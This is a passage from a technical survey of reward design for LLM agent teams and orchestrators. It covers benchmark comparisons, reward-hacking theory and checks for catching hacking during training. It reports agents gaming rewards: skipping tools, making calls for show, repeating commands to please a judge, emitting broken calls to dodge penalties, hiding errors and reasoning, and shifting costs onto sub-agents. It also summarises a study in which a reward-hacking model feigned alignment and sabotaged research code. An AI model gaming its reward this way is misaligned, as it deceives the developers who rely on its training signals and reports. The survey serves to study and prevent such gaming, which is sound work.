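- The efficiency score gives half a point for staying within 12,288 tokens and half a point for staying within 8 units of tool cost. Above either budget, its half-point falls in a straight line and reaches zero at twice the budget.

The parallelism bonus is capped. An orchestrator that makes five calls in four rounds already receives the full bonus and gains nothing by making more, so the bonus encourages spurious parallelism much less than a reward for every sub-agent would. But unlike Kimi's creation term, the bonus is a permanent part of the reward, so the orchestrator has a reason to make parallel calls even on a task that a single call would solve.

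The larger weakness is that the reward is not gated on correctness. The table compares a wrong rollout that meets every target except correctness with a correct one that makes one call at a time, uses two tools and far exceeds both budgets.

| Score | Correct but slow | Wrong but tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Format | 1 | 1 |
| Diversity | 0 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

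A wrong answer can therefore earn more than a correct one. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the orchestrator's average accuracy over eight benchmarks to 70.5%, from 63.4% after it had learned to imitate successful rollouts. Most rollouts may have met the format and diversity targets, in which case the outcome would have decided many of the comparisons.

Imitation also kept the orchestrator making calls, as the creation bonus does in PARL. When *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* skipped this stage and began with reinforcement learning, many early calls failed because the orchestrator wrote them incorrectly, and it drifted towards answering directly in a single turn. Training it first to imitate 4,470 successful rollouts prevented this without adding a reward term that would have to be removed later.

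Puppeteer, an orchestrator that Dang and colleagues introduced in 2025, activates agents one after another. Its reward is the task result minus a penalty for computation. When agents work one at a time, this penalty also discourages delay, because every additional step lengthens the run. In a parallel team, computation and delay do not always increase together, as the critical-steps example showed, so a designer who wants to limit both has to penalize each of them.

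The table summarises what each reward covers.

| Orchestrator | How the outcome counts | Charge for time | Charge for resources | Reward for parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Main term | Limit on critical steps | None for total steps | Bonus that fades to zero |
| ToolOrchestra | Gate | Wall-clock time, weighted by the user | Dollar cost, weighted by the user | None |
| ParaManager | One of four equal scores | None | Tokens and tool cost above a budget | Permanent bonus with a ceiling |
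| Puppeteer | Main term | Indirect, through computation | Computation | None |

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* compared three of these systems on four sets of mathematics problems, using the same models and tools for each system. It also tested a version of ParaManager that makes one call at a time.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer | 74.2% | 45,932 | 558 s |
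| ToolOrchestra | 77.0% | 65,815 | 757 s |
| ParaManager, one call at a time | 76.5% | 46,801 | 660 s |
| ParaManager | 82.3% | 55,063 | 529 s |

Parallel calls made ParaManager 20% faster and raised its accuracy by almost 6 points, but increased its token use by 18%. The reward penalized token use but not time, so the speedup came from the parallelism bonus or from the higher accuracy that parallel calls brought.

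Puppeteer used the fewest tokens, as expected, since its reward penalised computation. ToolOrchestra was the slowest, although its training had penalised latency. This is weak evidence against its reward, because ParaManager had trained with these tools on mathematics problems and the other two had not. A policy that learned to save time with one set of tools may not do so with different tools.

Before training, ParaManager sent most of its work to one of the three available models. Training also led it to divide its calls almost equally among them, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* interprets this as using the models' complementary strengths. An orchestrator choosing at random would produce the same split, so the percentages alone don't show that ParaManager matched models to tasks. Replacing all three with a single model lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points,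 which is better evidence that the variety helped.

### More sub-agents do not guarantee more speed

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, giving each model the same pool of sub-agents. It recorded the average number of sub-agents running at once and the time gain, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took.

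Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer than Kimi and had at least as large a speedup. Gao and colleagues attribute such differences to waiting and repeated work. Dividing the work unevenly can alone produce them. If an orchestrator gives one sub-agent a 60-minute job and ten others 4-minute jobs, the work takes 60 minutes in parallel instead of 100 in sequence, a speedup of about 1.7. Four sub-agents with 25 minutes of work each would have a speedup of 4.

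The time gain is also flawed, because it compares a team with the same work done in sequence rather than with a competent single agent. If three sub-agents each do 10 minutes of useful work in parallel, the gain is 3. If three more repeat that work alongside them, the gain rises to 6, although the user waits just as long. Used as a reward, this ratio would encourage duplicated work. Moonshot's comparison with a single agent at the same target score is a better measure of time saved.

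Kimi K2.5 did poorly on several tasks that resemble its training. It scored 36.5 on downloading files (the best open-weight score was 79.5), 22.5 on understanding multiple documents (best 39.0) and 12.1 on wide search (best 35.2). Its average over all eight tasks was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, the strongest orchestrator. Kimi did better at tasks that depend on assigning roles, with the highest scores among open models for finding the causes of system failures and for a treasure hunt.

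Gao and colleagues used a different framework and different sub-agents from Moonshot, so their results don't refute Moonshot's. They also barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself. That rule makes serial collapse impossible, but it also prevents the benchmark from testing how well an orchestrator decides when to work alone. The low scores suggest that skill learned with one set of frozen sub-agents may not transfer fully to another.

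Delegation sometimes reduced performance. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but on file downloads it scored 34.3 with a team and 40.1 alone.

On five of the eight kinds of task, spending more also did not consistently bring better results. Qwen3-30B, the smallest orchestrator tested, often led to higher costs and worse results than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. A small orchestrator is cheap to run, but its decisions determine how much work the rest of the team does. ToolOrchestra's savings came from a small model whose training reward accounted for the cost of that work, while Gao and colleagues tested orchestrators without such training.

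Gao and colleagues also used a language model to grade how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Orchestrators received the lowest grades overall for combining the results, which none of the auxiliary terms in the four rewards above measures. If an orchestrator leaves half of the sub-agents' findings out of the answer, only the outcome reward can correct the mistake. Kimi's finish rate, for example, is still at its maximum as long as every sub-agent completed its part.

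## How agents game shaped rewards

Most auxiliary signals don't fully track the quality of the work. Kimi's finish rate, for example, can be high even when an orchestrator ignores its sub-agents' findings. Training can widen the gap between reward and quality, even if the agent doesn't intend it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raised the reward, whether or not the work improved.

### When a reward can be hacked

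Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the agent trains on. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. Moving from π to π′ then improves the training score and makes the real result worse.

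An agent can game a proxy reward if switching from one policy to another raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that such a pair of policies nearly always exists when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that randomize between actions. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping preserves the order, so adding it to the true reward is safe. A lasting penalty on tool calls is safe only if it exactly matches the designer's real preference.

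Suppose the designer's true reward gives 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.02 per call, but the training reward deducts 0.05. A call is then worth making if it adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of success, but it raises the training reward only if it adds more than 5. In an earlier example, four searches raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, an average of 3.75 points per search. The searches raise the true reward from 0.60 to 0.67 but lower the training reward from 0.60 to 0.55, so the agent is rewarded for skipping searches that the designer would want it to make.

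The theorem depends on the range of policies available. If the software offers only a few fixed strategies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. For instance, if the agent had to choose between no searches and four searches that raised accuracy to 85%, searching would earn more reward under either per-search penalty. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because these still form a continuous range. The theorem proves only that there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Experiments are needed to determine whether training will find such a pair and how much the designer would lose.

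### Avoiding tools

Agents can learn to avoid tools even when they aren't penalized for using them. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The main agent receives up to 64 frames from the whole video and can request several clips at once. Sub-agents, which are copies of the same model, each examine one clip and return a written summary.

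The agent first learned to imitate examples with tool calls, and averaged 2.5 calls per rollout. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The average dropped to zero by step 7, within about 400 rollouts at 56 per step. Unlike the reward in the call-count collapse described earlier, this one did not favour fewer calls.

Yang and colleagues explain that the still frames were often enough to answer the question, so rollouts with tool calls had no consistent advantage. That explains why training didn't encourage calls, but not why they vanished so quickly. Formatting errors are a likely additional cause. Before reinforcement learning, only 47.4% of sampled rollouts contained a complete tool call that the software could read. If, for example, clips raise accuracy from 60% to 66% but 30% of the attempts to request them fail and ruin the answer, rollouts that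 attempt a call are correct only 46% of the time, so training would discourage calls.

In the training logs, the number of calls fell while accuracy fluctuated between 45% and 74%. The share of readable tool calls fell to 18.2% at step 9, and the share of complete answers fell from 30.1% to 19.6%. A designer who watched only accuracy could have missed these declines.

A penalty for skipping tools kept the agent calling them, but its formatting was still poor. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent instead for closing the tags that mark its reasoning and its answer, and varied the number of still frames between 4 and 64 so that some questions were hard to answer without a clip. The full method also rewarded well-formed tool calls.

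| Training | Calls per rollout | Format score | Accuracy on LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.50 | 0.13 | 58.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 0.13 | 57.5% |
| With tag rewards | 0.19 | 0.35 | 59.6% |
| With varied frames | 1.36 | 0.10 | 58.4% |
| Full method | 0.21 | 0.41 | 60.4% |
| Full method without the reward for calls | 0.04 | 0.33 | 57.2% |

Even the full method kept less than a tenth of the original calls. But these averages come from training, where the software samples responses at random to encourage exploration. In testing, where the software always chose the most likely next token, the same agent requested clips on at least 99.6% of questions in every benchmark. Few tool calls during training therefore don't show that an agent will avoid tools when it is used.

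The loss from tool avoidance was also small. Ordinary GRPO and the full method differed by 2.9 points on LongVideoBench and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on the other five test sets. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Skipping a clip that would not have changed the answer is sensible, and counts as gaming only if the designer needed the agent to check.

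### Calls made for show

In the full method, most of the remaining calls depended on a reward for making them. Such a reward can cause the opposite problem, where an agent calls tools but ignores the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and defines it as earning a high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

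DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, was retrained with a larger set of tools and a reward that covered only format and correct answers. It then made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it finds. It therefore searched repeatedly and rarely read the results in full.

An agent may favor one tool because it is the most useful, so a lopsided choice of tools doesn't prove gaming. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets and slightly higher on the other two. In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool result with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it needed. This is strong evidence about that step, but they published one example and no rate, so it doesn't show how often the agent ignored its tools.

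In the logs, Ma and colleagues track the entropy of tool use, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls:

H = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 when the agent uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. H fell steadily during DeepResearcher's training. Calculating H takes little compute, but it does not detect an agent that spreads its calls evenly and ignores every result.

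Their remedy makes the agent declare how it used each result. After every tool call, the agent has to state whether the result helped and, if so, cite the passages. The reward then has three equally weighted parts:

- The citation score is the average over these declarations. A declaration earns 1 if it is well formed, consistent and cites real passages, and −1 otherwise.
- The evidence test replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of a "yes, this helped" declaration drops. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent said that a result didn't help, the test inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
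- The answer score begins mainly as a judge's assessment of whether the cited passages support the answer, and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

As written, this formula still rewards some calls made for show. A declaration that a result didn't help, with no citation, is valid and earns the full citation score. Late in training, an agent that answers correctly from memory earns about 0.33, because its citation and evidence scores are zero. If it first makes one useless call and correctly declares it unhelpful, it earns about 0.67, even if it scores zero on the evidence test. That test also measures the declaration rather than the answer, so an agent could learn to recognise irrelevant text and still answer from memory.

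The trained agent still did better than DeepResearcher with the same tools. A judge model marked 67.2% of its answers correct on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for DeepResearcher. The reward may not explain the whole gain, because the agent, unlike DeepResearcher, first learned from examples written by GPT-5. But training on those examples alone reached only 45.5% and 41.9%, so reinforcement learning clearly contributed.

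### Repeated commands that satisfy a judge

When a language model judges whether an agent followed a good process, the agent can learn to appear to follow one without doing so. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and work in a computer terminal. Each agent first wrote a plan with several stages, such as finding the fault and testing the repair. At the end of each stage, code checked some of the conditions the agent had to meet, and a language model judged the rest.

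One such condition requires an agent to repeatedly try to fix a problem and test the result. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues also saw agents print meaningless text and repeat commands that only read files. In the logs, responses grew longer, but the extra commands contributed little to the solution.

To counter this, they wrote checks that flag such commands automatically. The checks only impose penalties, so an agent can't collect a bonus by making many acceptable calls. Before any penalty, a step's reward depends on the task and the stage:

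| Result | Stage met its conditions | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A flagged command earns −1 instead, unless its reward was already lower. If the checks flag nothing, a solved task earns more than an unsolved one, however the judge scores them. The stage scores and penalties apply only when none of the rollouts on a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise, the outcome alone determines the reward.

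Groups with no successes are the most vulnerable to gaming because their outcome rewards are all equal. Every difference in reward then comes from the stage scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. The penalty on flagged commands doesn't fully remove the incentive to game the scores. If repeating a test gets the judge to pass the stage, the flagged command earns −1 and the stage's other steps earn −0.8, which is still better than the −1.2 every step earns if the stage fails.

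The checks worked better in practice than this arithmetic implies. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. The agent trained with the checks almost never repeated commands in the ways they flag. In the agent trained without them, such repetition rose 66.8% above its level before training. That agent also made 18.7% more tool calls than the other and solved fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified, at 49.4% compared with 56.0%.

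This is the clearest measurement of gaming among these cases because only the penalty changed between the two runs, but it is a single comparison on one model. The checks also cover only listed patterns, so an agent could avoid a rule against identical commands by changing an unimportant argument each time. A strict rule could also penalize repetition that is often reasonable, such as checking twice whether a long job has finished.

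### Errors that escape the penalty

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. The company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model avoided bad scores.

In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so these examples never received a negative reward. The model began producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating the broken calls as negative examples.

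Training could encourage behaviour that it never scored, probably because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. If valid attempts at hard tasks usually earn low rewards, training makes those attempts less likely and all other responses more likely, including broken calls. Group-relative training would limit this effect by comparing attempts at the same task, but a real user normally receives only one response, so there is no other attempt to compare it with.

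This case qualifies the earlier advice about removing bad data. It is safe to discard a rollout because the starting code was missing, since the agent can't cause that, but if invalid calls also lead to discards, the agent can make one to avoid a task it expects to fail. The logs would then show a growing share of discarded rollouts, concentrated on difficult requests, but only if the software counts rollouts before removing them.

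In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's code edits, so a response without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Some questions are useful, but the reward kept favouring them over edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

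The published account describes the broken calls as deliberate, but it includes no transcripts and no figures for how often either behaviour occurred, so it is stronger evidence of a pattern of behaviour than of intent. It is still good evidence that the problems were real, because it comes from the team that ran the training and found the faults.

### Work hidden from the count

An agent can also lower a penalty by doing the same work in a form that counts for less. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a length penalty on a weighted sum of six quantities: the tokens used for reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final message, plus the numbers of calls and turns. If x is this sum, the penalty is

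C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q determine the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only 0.30. The penalty therefore encourages quick answers to easy requests and leaves room for long work on hard ones. It also does little to discourage waste once a rollout is already long.

During training, the model began to write long reasoning in code comments. It also sometimes stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal. Cursor added more rewards in response to such behaviour, but doesn't say what caused these changes or how common they were.

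Both changes are consistent with the agent avoiding the penalty. Suppose a reasoning token has a weight of 1 and a token inside a tool call has a weight of 0.5. Moving 400 tokens of reasoning into a comment then lowers the weighted sum by 200. One terminal command can also search and edit several files, which would otherwise take several calls. Cursor hasn't published the weights, so this explanation is a conjecture. The agent may also have used the terminal more because it was the easiest tool to use well.

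If the shaped reward led agents to move text from their reasoning into code comments and to bundle several operations into one command, a penalty on total tokens would remove the gain from moving text, and counting the operations inside each command would remove the gain from bundling. A reviewer could spot moved text by comparing the length of the reasoning with the length of the code comments.

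### Costs moved to another agent

Agents in a team have more ways to keep work from being penalized than a single agent does. An orchestrator penalized only for its own calls can increase its reward by delegating. The table shows by how much, using three hypothetical ways to handle the same kind of task and a penalty of 0.05 per call.

| Method | Orchestrator's calls | Team's calls | Success rate | Reward, orchestrator's calls only | Reward, all calls |
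|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 8 | 8 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Delegates to three sub-agents | 2 | 20 | 80% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Delegates, with worse results | 2 | 20 | 60% | 0.50 | −0.40 |

When the reward counts only the orchestrator's calls, delegation scores higher than working alone, even when it uses two and a half times as many calls and succeeds less often. Working alone scores best in this example if the reward counts every call the team makes. Training with the incomplete count would reduce the orchestrator's calls while the team's total, or the bill from the tool provider, rose.

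This is an inference from the reward formula, not a measured result. The cases at Cursor make it more plausible, since one model moved its reasoning into comments and another avoided risky edits by handing the next step back to the user. But neither case involved a team, and the published accounts don't show that cost caused either change.

Counting every sub-agent's calls against the team fixes the example, but the count can still miss work done inside a tool. A research service may count as one call even though it runs a language model that makes thirty searches. Penalizing the team by the service's actual price, as ToolOrchestra does, solves this as long as the price reflects the work. These formulas also leave out the user's time, so an agent that asks unnecessary questions can still appear efficient.

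### Failures specific to teams

Zhang lists five ways teams game their rewards. Zhang states that published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two, but does not say which. The evidence for the five varies a good deal.

| Failure | What earns the reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious parallelism | Creating sub-agents | Moonshot designed its reward to prevent it, but published no rate |
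| Free-riding | Using teammates' work without contributing | Jha and colleagues measured it in a controlled task |
| Message padding | Longer messages that a judge scores more highly | Zhang reports it in debates between agents, without figures |
| Tool spam | Extra tool calls | Wang and colleagues measured a related case in one agent, where the calls satisfied a judge |
| Judges and agents that drift together | Answers that share the judge's mistakes | Conjecture, supported by tests that reveal judges' errors |

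To reduce tool spam, Zhang recommends rewarding a call only if it contributes to the final result, and cites Agent Lightning as an example. But Agent Lightning's published experiments used no tool rewards, so they don't test this remedy.

Agents can learn to pad their messages when a judge scores each message separately. Suppose a sub-agent finds the date its team needs and reports it in 50 words. The judge gives this report 0.7, and gives 0.8 to a 400-word version that adds background. Group-relative training then favours the longer report, although the added text contains nothing the orchestrator needs and makes the report eight times as long. In the logs, messages would grow longer while the team's success rate stayed flat.

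Zhang points to *Debate-as-Reward*, which scores how a debate is resolved and ignores message length. This removes the direct incentive to pad, though a long message could still help an agent win if the judge prefers detail. A penalty on message tokens would limit padding, but could also lead sub-agents to leave out facts that the orchestrator needs. Rewarding the sub-agent for what the next agent achieves, as in the experiment with the mathematics reasoner and its helper, ties the score more closely to the message's usefulness.

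Drift between judges and agents is harder to detect. If the judge stays fixed, only the agent changes, and it learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, such as the repeated commands in *Lean4AgenticRL*. If the judge also learns, for instance because it shares parameters with the agent or trains on the team's own answers, its standards can change too. Approval might then rise from 60% to 90% while the share of correct answers, measured independently, stays at 55%.

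Zhang warns particularly about judges from the same model family as the agents. Such a judge may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Benchmarks for judges can reveal this problem but can't prevent it. CriticLean, a method Zhang cites, trains its judge against a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. The program's standard doesn't change when the agents do, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a standard.

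### Wider harm

Most of the failures above waste resources or reduce accuracy. More seriously, an agent that learns to game its reward may also become less trustworthy elsewhere. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this by giving a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it on real training environments they knew were vulnerable.

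The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the tasks it cheated on. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and, in one test, tried to sabotage research code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the shortcut itself than from learning to break a rule. It also limits what the study implies for efficiency rewards. The model cheated on checks of the outcome, and the researchers had supplied the information and chosen vulnerable tasks. An agent that skips a search because calls carry a penalty may not learn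 anything similar.

The study varied how the model learned to cheat and how the instructions described cheating. It did not compare rewards with and without a penalty for calls or time, so it also does not isolate efficiency shaping as a cause.

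## Testing a shaped reward before, during and after training

Several of the failures described above follow from the reward's arithmetic, so a designer can find them before training by scoring a few made-up rollouts. Others appear only in the training logs, and some only when the team is compared with one trained on the outcome alone.

### Before training: scoring invented rollouts

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared how published rewards for self-driving cars score a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

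For a team that uses tools, the four rollouts from the first section already include an efficient success (A), an inefficient success (B), an idle failure (C) and a padded failure (D). A fifth rollout, E, tests for hidden errors. Like D, it ends in a wrong answer after 15 calls, 5 of which fail, but the agent runs its calls through code that catches each error and returns an empty result, so the log records no failed calls.

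No failure should score higher than a success. E also should not score higher than D, because hiding the errors did not improve the work. The table shows test results for five rewards, each of which starts from 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | E | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.05 per call | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.75 | −0.75 | None here |
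| Subtract 0.12 per call | 0.28 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −1.80 | −1.80 | C beats B |
| Subtract the recorded failure rate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.00 | E beats D |
| Add 0.2 per call recorded as successful | 2.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 3.00 | E beats everything |
| Multiply by 1 − 0.5 × calls/20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None here |

With the bonus for successful calls, both successes in the original four rollouts still score above both failures. The flaw appears when E is added, because the agent hides its errors in that rollout and earns the most. Recording errors on the tool's server, where the agent can't catch them, would lower E's score to 2.00. But a failed rollout with 12 successful calls would still earn 2.40, more than A.

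E differs from D in only one way, so the difference between their scores is exactly the effect of hiding errors. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of minimal edit for finding loopholes. The designer takes a rollout with the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the scores.

A few examples can miss a problem at the extremes, so the designer should also compare the worst possible success with the best possible failure. If rollouts can have up to 20 calls, the reward with the 0.05 penalty per call is zero for both a correct answer after 20 calls and a wrong answer after none. The multiplied reward is 0.5 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

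The designer should also calculate the advantages, because a reward can rank the rollouts correctly and still fail to discourage giving up. With the 0.05 penalty, C's reward equals the average of the five rollouts, so its advantage is zero, whereas the multiplied reward gives C a negative advantage.

### Before training: checking the trade-offs

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure this by calculating an indifference point, the chance of success at which a gamble and a safe choice have the same expected reward. By this measure, all nine driving rewards favor driving over staying parked, even for a car that is only as safe as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

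Suppose a team can stop after two calls with a wrong answer, or make ten more calls and solve the task with probability p. With the 0.05 penalty, the two choices are equal when

p × 0.40 + (1 − p) × (−0.60) = −0.10

so continuing pays only if p is above 50%. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, the threshold is 20%. With the multiplied reward it is zero, so ten more calls are worth making even if they succeed once in a thousand attempts. That reward passed the ordering test, but a designer who pays for the calls may not want it.

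To summarise how well a reward matches a person's ranking, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of rollouts that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as all the rollouts start from the same distribution of states.

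If the designer's order is A, B, C, D, E, the five rewards in the table score 0.95, 0.74, 0.74, −0.20 and 0.84. The bonus for successful calls scores far below the others. But the coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so the 0.12 penalty scores 0.74 even though it ranks giving up above a correct answer. The coefficient is therefore more useful for comparing rewards that have already passed the ordering test. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners chose a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. The study used a simple simulated task, so the benefit for teams of language models is unknown.

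### During training: what to log

The total reward can rise because the team solves more tasks or because it collects more of an auxiliary term. Six other measurements help to tell these apart:

- Task success on a fixed set of held-out tasks, without any shaping.
- Calls per solved task, which is the whole team's calls, including those in failed rollouts, divided by the number of successes. For rollouts A to D this is 35/2 = 17.5, although the two successes average only 9 calls.
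- The share of rollouts with no tool calls.
- The share of groups in which every rollout succeeds.
- Each agent's share of the calls and messages.
- Failures by cause, such as an invalid call, a server fault, a broken task or a time limit. The software should count these before it discards any rollouts.

Measuring only success can miss a loss of tool use. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, validation accuracy on questions about images rose to 59.2% while the share of rollouts that used the zoom tool fell to about 2% by step 80.

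Comparing several logs can help narrow down why a reward collapsed. In one run that *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes, a coding agent's training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps. Its reward on held-out tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014, so the decline was not an error in the training measurement. Setup failures did not explain it either, because they affected at most 1.6% of rollouts and came more than ten steps after the collapse. The cause was visible in a typical late rollout, where the agent wrote its shell commands as ordinary text and never called the tool. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) likewise attributes such collapses mainly to the structure of the output rather than a lack of ability. Training on good examples beforehand prevented them.

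The share of groups in which every rollout succeeds matters because only the auxiliary terms determine the advantages in those groups. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 20% of prompts produced any difference in reward when the reward depended on correct calls. During most of training, if every rollout for a prompt was correct, the chance that all would be correct again in the next pass through the data was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks. With a penalty on calls, these solved prompts can therefore keep pushing the team towards fewer calls.

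Message counts can miss an idle agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied a trained pair in which one agent plans and the other reasons. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages, which a count would record as participation. The study therefore blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and measured how much the later text changed. A small change meant the message had little influence.

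The orchestrator can also cause an uneven division of work. Zhang describes orchestrators that send nearly all the work to one sub-agent that is only slightly better than the others, and reports no general remedy.

The table lists patterns worth investigating. The thresholds are suggestions and have no experimental basis.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises for 20 steps while held-out success stays flat | The team is collecting an auxiliary term | Plot each term separately and read the highest-scoring failures |
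| More than half of rollouts make no calls, and success holds | The tasks don't need tools, or the penalty is too strong | Compare success with tools disabled and with one call required |
| Calls disappear and success collapses | The agent no longer formats calls correctly | Look for commands written as ordinary text |
| Calls per solved task fall, and so does success | The team gives up on long tasks | Split success by the number of calls each task needs |
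| Every rollout succeeds in more than half of groups | The tasks have become easy, so efficiency terms dominate | Calculate how much each term contributes to the advantages |
| One agent makes over 80% of the calls | Useful specialisation, free-riding or biased delegation | Rerun some tasks without each of the other agents |
| The orchestrator's calls fall but the bill doesn't | The work has moved to sub-agents or into a tool | Count every agent's calls and compare them with the provider's records |
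| Recorded errors fall but server errors don't | The agent is hiding errors | Compare the two logs call by call |

### After training: comparing with an outcome-only run

The basic control is a team that starts from the same model, trains on the same tasks with the outcome reward alone, and uses the same amount of computation. Without this control, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the shaped reward from that of training in general. Matching the number of training steps doesn't guarantee equal computation, because a team that makes fewer calls produces shorter rollouts. Counting only the computation for rollouts is also misleading. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts.

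The designer should then remove one auxiliary term at a time and retrain. A reward with five auxiliary terms gives seven versions to test: the full reward, the outcome-only reward, and five versions that each omit one term. Training each version three times takes 21 runs. When two terms measure nearly the same thing, removing only one may have little effect because the other still provides a similar signal, so the designer should also test removing both. All versions should use the same method of calculating advantages, since removing a term can change how strongly normalisation magnifies the others.

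Repeated training runs matter because a small gain can depend on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics. In the main run, the new method's first-attempt success rate was 1.0 percentage point higher than GRPO's, but with two other seeds it was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. When *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds, the standard deviations stayed below 1.6 points and no seed reversed the ranking of its method and GRPO.

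Efficiency gains are often easier to establish than gains in success. *QLPO* (2026) trained models to give shorter answers, using three seeds for each model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average answer length fell by 27%. Accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for GRPO, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average length fell by 49%, again with little change in accuracy.

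### After training: plotting success against cost

Suppose a shaped team solves 66% of tasks with an average of 10 calls, while an outcome-only team solves 80% with 40. The outcome-only team might also solve 66% with 10 calls if its call limit were lower, so these two results don't show which training method offers the better trade-off. The designer has to run both teams at several call limits and plot success against the calls they actually make. The table gives invented results.

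| Average calls by the whole team | Outcome-only team | Shaped team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 66% |
| 20 | 74% | 70% |
| 40 | 80% | 71% |

Here the shaped team does better than the outcome-reward team on a budget of 10 calls but worse on 20, so a test at only one of these budgets would miss the reversal.

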